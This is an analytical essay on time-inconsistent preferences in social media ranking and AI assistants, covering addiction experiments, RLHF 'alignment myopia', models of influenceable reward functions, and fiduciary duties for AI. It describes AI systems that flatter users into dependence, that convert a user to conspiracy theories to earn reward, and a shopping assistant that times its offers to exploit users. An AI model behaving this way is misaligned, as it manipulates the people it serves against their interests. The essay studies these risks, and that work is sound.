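*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes an experiment that measured how much social media use people would rather avoid. In 2020, about 2,000 American adults recruited through Facebook advertisements installed an app that recorded their phone use. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

They paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. Six weeks after the payments ended, these participants still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that use is habit-forming. Kleinberg and colleagues leave habits out of their model. If habits matter this much, engagement today partly reflects what a platform showed people earlier, so it is an even less direct measure of what they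 want.

Other participants could set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. The limits were optional, but 89 per cent used them, and average use in the group fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks.

Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimate that people would use social media 31 per cent less if they had no self-control problems, a reduction of 48 minutes a day. The limits people set reduced use by less than half that amount. One likely reason is that participants were partly unaware of their self-control problems and paid little attention to how habits form, as Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) found in the original paper on the experiment.

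The effect also varied widely around the average. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. A platform that discounted everyone's engagement by 31 per cent would therefore misjudge most of its users.

The gains from using social media less were modest. The payments raised an overall index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people concentrated better, and had no significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. The limits had a smaller effect on the index, which could have been due to chance. Allcott and colleagues stress that people can overuse something and still get a lot of value from it. The participants were not representative of American adults, and short videos have become much more popular since 2020, so the figure of 31 per cent may not apply to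 the wider population today.

Time limits show that people want to use the apps less, but not which content they would rather do without. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) claims that behavioural data disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions, so algorithms learn what people react to rather than what they would choose on reflection. Milli and colleagues had tested a similar claim on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then saw the tweets from both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

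Users rated the tweets from the engagement ranking only slightly higher than those from the chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations. They rated the political tweets it selected 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological list, and those tweets expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking. For political tweets, then, what held people's attention differed from what they said they wanted.

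### Asking users

One remedy is to ask people what they want to see and rank posts by their answers. Milli and colleagues simulated this by picking, from about twenty tweets per user, the ten that the user most wanted to see. The new list was less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking, but almost all of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the opponents remained about as common. Favouring one's own side may therefore be partly a considered preference, not just an impulse that reflection would correct. The simulation used only about twenty tweets per user, so it can't show what would happen if users could choose from everything on the site, which might include more civil posts by their opponents.

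Platforms already use surveys. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking randomly chosen users how well a video matches their interests. Only 48.3 per cent of the matches predicted by the company's earlier rules for guessing interests were correct. A model trained on the answers raised the figure to 63.2 per cent. In a test on more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4 per cent and total engagement by 5.2 per cent.

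Meta presents the increases in engagement and retention as evidence that the new model works. But a platform that keeps a survey measure only if it also raises engagement will ignore the answers when they conflict with engagement. The survey question is also narrow, because a video can match someone's interests perfectly when she would rather be asleep.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how satisfied they were with a whole session and checking whether satisfaction rises with its length. Their model shows how a platform could misread the result. With p at 0.75 and q at 0.9, a user roughly breaks even on a session of 6 items, gains 3.3 from one of 20 and 7.7 from one of 30, because system 2 stayed interested during most long sessions. Surveyed users would report more satisfaction with longer sessions, even though raising p any further would make them worse off. The platform would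 learn more by comparing surveys from before and after it changed the content.

### Counting return visits

Surveys are scarcer than records of behaviour, so some researchers look for behaviour that system 2 controls. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) propose using the timing of users' return visits to separate what benefits them from what merely engages them. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest tracking how many people use a platform and how often they come back.

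This works in their model. Suppose users differ in W, the value of their time elsewhere. With p at 0.5 and q at 0.9, users visit if their W is at most 1.36. If the platform raises p to 0.75, the cut-off falls to 1.15 and some users leave. If it raises q to 0.917 instead, the cut-off rises to 1.38 and a few join. Sessions average 13 items either way, but the platform can now tell the two changes apart by the number of visitors.

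This relies on system 2 deciding when to visit and correctly predicting what will happen, and neither is certain. In the phone experiment, over 70 per cent of participants said they often or always checked their phones immediately on waking, which sounds more like a habit than a decision. A naive user also returns because she mispredicts her visits. With p at 0.85, she expects to see 10 items and gain 5, but she sees almost 16 and loses 0.7. As long as she still expects to stop in time, she will return the next day. Her frequent visits and long sessions would both look like satisfaction.

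Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta (2026) give a further reason for doubt in *Retentive Relevance*. They surveyed people in 18 countries about videos the users had just seen. A model based on users' past behaviour and other data predicted with 78 per cent accuracy whether they would return the next day. Adding their answers about whether the video had been worth their time didn't improve the prediction, but adding their answers about how likely they were to return for similar posts raised the accuracy to 83 per cent.

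One video may matter too little to affect whether someone returns. Still, if return visits closely tracked what people thought was worth their time, the first question should help. The second asks people to predict their behaviour, and a smoker who wants to quit can correctly predict that he will smoke tomorrow. Bakhshi and colleagues also ran a 14-day test that ranked videos partly by predicted answers to the second question. Complaints fell and visits rose slightly, but they caution that the results don't establish any longer-run benefit to users.

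A user who understands the algorithm could try to train it by skipping items that would hold her too long. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) studies how much foresight this takes, in a model where system 2 decides whether she engages with an item and system 1 decides for how long. When she skips an item, she gives up something now and improves only her later recommendations. People who care least about the future therefore have the least reason to skip, though they may need the better recommendations most.

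### Letting users set limits

Time limits don't require the platform to work out what anyone wants, because users choose the limits themselves. The platform can also learn from users' choices. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that if more people ask for break reminders while a platform is optimising for engagement, the platform can infer that the extra engagement is making them worse off.

Imposing breaks on everyone is riskier. Suppose a break replaces one item in ten. The break has no value to the user, never tempts her to continue and never satisfies her interest. With q at 0.9 and p at 0.833, breaks raise her utility from 0 to 0.9, because they give system 2 a chance to leave. With p at 0.5, they lower it from 4 to 3.1, because they mostly interrupt items she wanted to see.

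Voluntary limits avoid that problem, but they help only people who expect to need them. Allcott and colleagues guided participants through setting limits that matched their stated ideal use, and they think simply offering the feature would have had a smaller effect. Limits also leave the ranking unchanged, so someone who allows herself half an hour a day still spends it on whatever the algorithm predicts will hold her attention.

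## AI assistants whose users' preferences conflict or change

Developers of AI assistants also learn what people want from their reactions, but they ask for opinions instead of counting clicks. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same request and say which they prefer. The developer then trains the assistant to give more answers like the preferred ones.

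Each comparison records only the view of the self who has just read the answers. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. The answer "They're probably just busy" comforts her and may be reasonable once, but weeks of such answers can delay an honest look at the relationship.

Suppose a comforting answer is worth 4 to her at once, while a candid one is worth 1 at once and spares her 5 units of trouble a month later. If β is ½ and she doesn't discount in any other way, then just after reading she values comfort at 4 and candour at 1 + 5/2 = 3.5, so she rates the comforting answer higher. Asked a week earlier, she would have halved everything and preferred candour by 3 to 2. A paid rater who won't have the later trouble might count only the 4 and the 1.

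She may also prefer comfort for reasons unrelated to present bias. Or she may mistakenly believe that the other person really is busy, in which case better information would change her rating. The rating alone doesn't show whether it came from present bias, another reason for preferring comfort, or a factual mistake.

### Evidence and proposals

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), Denton, Davani and colleagues call this reliance on immediate preferences "alignment myopia". Like Anderson and colleagues, they rely on other people's experiments. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that flattery from AI systems made people more dependent on those systems and less inclined to act for the good of others. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues found that people readily follow personal advice from AI systems, but that their well-being doesn't improve. In a year-long study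 of cancer specialists, AI tools first raised productivity and then gradually eroded expertise. Denton and colleagues also cite more favourable studies, including some in which AI companions reduced loneliness.

These findings are good evidence that people can like an assistant that does them little good, but weaker evidence that immediate ratings are the cause. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that training is only one influence among several. Neither paper reports the most direct test, which would be to train one assistant on immediate ratings and another on later ones, then compare their users after some months.

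The proposals go further than the evidence. Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer at least one optional mode trained and evaluated for long-term well-being. Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The company would follow up with willing users days or weeks later, and could eventually train the assistant toward whole conversations that people regret less. Denton and colleagues want developers to balance immediate and long-term value without fixing a single idea of what is good for people.

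Later ratings would show when a user wishes she had heard the truth sooner. But they still reflect only one of her selves, and the drinker's regret on Saturday was no more impartial than the craving on Friday. The assistant may also have influenced the later self. If it had persuaded the user that mixed signals are romantic, she might report no regret.

### When the assistant can change the user's mind

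Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this risk by making the user's reward function part of the state that the system acts on. Let s be the state of the world and θ the user's state of mind, which includes anything that affects how she judges events. An action a can change both:

(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁) ~ T(· | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ),

where T gives the probability of each result. The reward Rθ(s, a, s′) for the same event can differ between states of mind. Including θ in the model makes it possible to predict how the user will change, but the designer still has to decide which θ should judge each event.

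In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He starts out opposed to them and values each showing at −100. One showing turns him into a believer, who values each further showing at +100. If the system stops, he returns to his original views. Suppose a day without conspiracy theories is worth 0 to him in either state. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and the table applies each one to a three-day period.

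| Objective | Who judges each day | If Bob starts out opposed, the system shows them | If he starts out a believer, it shows them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is that day | Every day | Every day |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | Every day | Every day |
| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | Never | Every day |
| Natural shifts | Bob as he would have been that day without the system | Never | On the first day only |
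| Constrained real-time | Bob as he is that day, but the system may not alter how his views develop | Never | Never |
| Myopic | Bob as he is that day, with no thought for later days | Never | Every day |
| Privileged | Whichever Bob the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every possible Bob, each of whom must do at least as well as without the system | Never | Never |

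The first two objectives reward the system for converting Bob. Under real-time reward, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 after three days, compared with 0 for leaving him alone. Under final reward, the total is 300, because the converted Bob also approves of the first showing. Carroll and colleagues compare recommender systems to the real-time objective and RLHF to the final or myopic one. A rater judges an answer after reading it, so an answer that flatters or misleads her has already influenced her by the time she rates it.

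Limiting how far ahead the system plans helps only in some cases. Converting Bob yields no net gain within two days, so a system that planned no further ahead would leave him alone. But clickbait brings an immediate reward and disappoints people later, so a system with a short planning horizon would choose it, while one with a longer horizon might not.

A system that maximises a user's initial reward can keep the user's early preferences from changing. If Bob starts out as a believer, the system keeps him one, and if he somehow changed his mind, it would be optimal to change it back. But maximising the initial reward doesn't always preserve the initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which a man, Derek, strongly wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he became one. A system that maximises his initial reward makes him a poet and keeps him one, although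 by then he values each period at −10.

The more cautious objectives protect Bob but can also forbid useful help. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. Suppose a lonely man dreads joining a choir but would love it after one evening. The real-time and final objectives would lead the assistant to suggest the choir, as a good friend might. The constrained objective would forbid the suggestion because it would alter how his tastes develop, and ParetoUD would forbid it because his present self objects. The choir seems better than the conspiracy theories because of our views of singing and false beliefs, which the model leaves out.

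In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) consider ParetoUD so cautious that it would often recommend doing nothing. They propose that a system should improve people's well-being within five limits. It should avoid aggravating conflicts between a person's wants and her deeper commitments, and she should endorse what happened once it is over. It should limit how much and how fast it changes her preferences compared with some baseline, and it should not make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

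The converted Bob would pass the endorsement test, so the other limits have to protect him. The limit on false beliefs would protect him if the theories are false, and it would still allow the choir. The limit on influence could block both the theories and the choir, depending on how much change the designer permits. Kanwal and Tran offer a conceptual sketch without an experiment, and they don't specify how large each limit should be.

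### Preferences that change with the clock

Bob's preferences change because of what the system does, but a time-inconsistent user's ranking changes even if nobody influences her. Suppose a woman tells her assistant at night, "wake me at six", and at six says, "let me sleep". An extra hour in bed is worth 5 to her at the time, but having to catch up in the afternoon is worth −7. With a β of 0.6 and no other discounting, the hour is worth 0.6 × (5 − 7) = −1.2 to her at night and 5 − 0.6 × 7 = 0.8 at six.

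An assistant could learn something about the difference by waiting until the next evening. If she again asks it to wake her at six, she probably hasn't given up on early starts. The converted Bob, by contrast, would still want more conspiracy theories the next day. Carroll and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a woman with health problems tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. She could make the same request because she is tempted, because her health has improved, because she has come to care about other things, or because the assistant has talked her out of her worries.

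The distinction matters because an objective that treats one kind of user badly can suit another. Under real-time reward, the self at six values the extra hour of sleep at 5, and the afternoon self values its consequences at −7. Letting her sleep totals −2, so the assistant should wake her, as the long-run criterion also recommends. The objective that harmed Bob works well for her, provided that the assistant counts the afternoon's reward too, because a myopic assistant would count only the 5 and let her sleep.

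ParetoUD does worse because it forbids the assistant from waking her if she would otherwise oversleep, since waking her makes the self at six worse off by 0.8. An assistant that followed ParetoUD could not serve as an alarm clock for people who would oversleep without one.

### Four ways to answer "let me sleep"

Suppose also that she wakes up ill on one morning in ten, and that the extra hour in bed then gives her an immediate benefit of 15. She still loses 7 later, so by the long-run criterion she gains 8 from staying in bed. The assistant can't tell whether she is ill. The table compares four designs by that criterion, with getting up at six counted as 0.

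| Design | Ordinary morning | Morning when she is ill | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the latest instruction | Sleeps in, −2 | Sleeps in, 8 | −1 |
| Honour the earlier instruction | Gets up, 0 | Gets up, 0 | 0 |
| Ask at six whether she is sure | Sleeps in, −2 | Sleeps in, 8 | −1 |
| Follow an agreed rule that makes sleeping in cost 2 units of effort | Gets up, 0 | Sleeps in, 8 − 2 = 6 | 0.6 |

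Obeying the latest instruction gives authority to the acting self. It matches Sugden's view that people should be able to satisfy whatever preferences they want to act on at the time. The self at six would judge it the best design every morning. It is also the least paternalistic design, but it lets anyone who can choose when the user decides exploit that user. A shopping assistant that earns a commission could wait until late at night to make its offers, then truthfully say that it did what the user asked.

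An assistant that honours the earlier instruction gives authority to the planner. This is less paternalistic than it looks, since the user asked for it, but she may not see it that way at six. The assistant also ignores whatever she has learned overnight. In the example, the two policies do equally well if she is ill on one morning in five, and obeying the latest instruction does better if she is ill more often. Honouring the earlier instruction also doesn't prevent exploitation, because a company can sell plans to people when they feel optimistic, as gyms do with memberships.

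Her answer depends on when the assistant asks, so asking is not neutral. At six she says she is sure she wants to stay in bed, because staying there is worth 0.8 to her, but at night she would say the opposite. The assistant could instead ask whether she is ill, which is a better question because it is about a fact. But if saying yes gets her another hour in bed, she has a reason to say it every morning, even when she is well.

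The agreed rule requires her to show through her actions how much she wants to sleep. She might have to solve some sums on her phone before the alarm stops for good. On an ordinary morning the extra hour is worth only 0.8 to her, so she gets up. When she is ill it is worth 15 − 0.6 × 7 = 10.8, so she does the sums and goes back to sleep. Any task that takes between 0.8 and 10.8 worth of effort would separate the two cases, and an easier task within that range wastes less effort.

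The rule still favours the planner, who writes it and may make it too strict. Someone who diets to the point of illness could write a rule that makes every lunch an ordeal. A rule therefore needs a way out, and it matters when that takes effect. Anderson and colleagues respond to the objection of paternalism by letting users override the assistant or leave the well-being mode. If the user can do this at six with one word, the assistant is just obeying her latest instruction. If a change takes effect only the next day, like the limits in the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, she can revise the rule but can't escape it in the moment. The rule would still need an exception for emergencies.

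Anderson and colleagues concede that optional modes don't remove all paternalism, because companies still choose the defaults and the labels. A user who picks "coach" has agreed to some pushback, but probably not to everything the company thinks a coach should do.

### A duty of loyalty

In the cases discussed so far, the assistant gains nothing from the user's choice, but the company that runs it often does. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) suggests borrowing from the law on fiduciaries, such as doctors, lawyers and trustees. A fiduciary has a legal duty to act with loyalty and care towards the person they serve, called the principal. The law imposes this duty where the principal depends on someone with more knowledge or power and can't spell out every instruction in a contract.

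Benthall and Shekman describe two models of loyalty. In the obedience model, the fiduciary follows the principal's directions, while in the best-interests model it uses more discretion in serving her. Their example of discretion is an email provider that keeps deleted messages for a while in case the user deleted them by accident. Legal scholars who want to extend these duties to online platforms favour the best-interests model, because users can't understand such systems well enough to give complete instructions. For the same reason, Benthall and Shekman hold that the principal's consent is not enough to fulfil the duty.

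Neither model specifies which self is the principal. An obedient assistant receives two conflicting instructions from the woman who wants to be woken, and an assistant that serves her best interests must first decide what they are. Benthall and Shekman list questions to help designers decide this, including whether to discount future rewards and by how much. They warn against just learning the answers from behaviour, because people may want a fiduciary precisely when they can't act in their own best interest. But they introduce reward learning with an equation that discounts future rewards exponentially, and a principal who fitted it would never give conflicting instructions.

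The law sometimes supplies a standard. Trustees, for example, must invest as a prudent investor would, whatever their own tastes. That standard draws on financial theory, but there is no comparable theory for deciding when to get up.

Another fiduciary duty, impartiality, seems more promising. A trustee with several beneficiaries may treat them unequally, but self-interest and favouritism must play no part in how the trustee balances their interests. If we treat the selves as beneficiaries, an assistant could side with the planner or the acting self, or weight them as Pettigrew proposes, but it couldn't side with a self because that self earns the company more. The shopping assistant that waits until late at night would break this duty. Fiduciary law is therefore better suited to preventing exploitation than to deciding which self has authority, and Benthall and Shekman stress that its application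 to AI is still unsettled.

### The time preferences of language models

An assistant that gives advice may also favour the present or the future without anyone intending it. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) presented 12 language models from six companies with a series of choices between smaller, earlier sums and larger, later ones, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. Each model gave the number of the question at which it would switch to the later sum, and the researchers converted that answer into a discount factor.

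The method could measure discount factors from 0.62, at which a delayed 20 cents is worth 12.4 cents now, to 0.95, at which it is worth 19. The researchers then told the models to be future-oriented or present-oriented and compared the results. The largest possible difference was 0.33, and only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini came close to it. Some models, including GPT-4o, discounted the future more heavily when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 and Google's Gemma gave the same answer in every trial, while a small Llama model's answers were scattered.

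The two responsive models also became more patient when told to act as a finance minister and less patient when told to imagine a national disaster. When told to act as an AI, they tended to favour the future. None of the 12 models changed its answers based on whether it was told to act as a person in Iran, Europe or the United States.

These results are weak evidence about the advice people get from assistants now. Companies have since released much more capable models, and the models in the study chose for themselves or for an imagined character, not for a user asking for help. The questions also measured only impatience. To test for time inconsistency, the researchers would have had to give a model the same choice twice, once in advance and once as if the day had come.

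Mazyaki and colleagues want assistants to adapt to each user's time preferences and long-term goals. These aims can conflict when the user is time-inconsistent. An assistant that perfectly matched the sleeper's time preferences would advise her at night to get up at six, then advise her at six to stay in bed.
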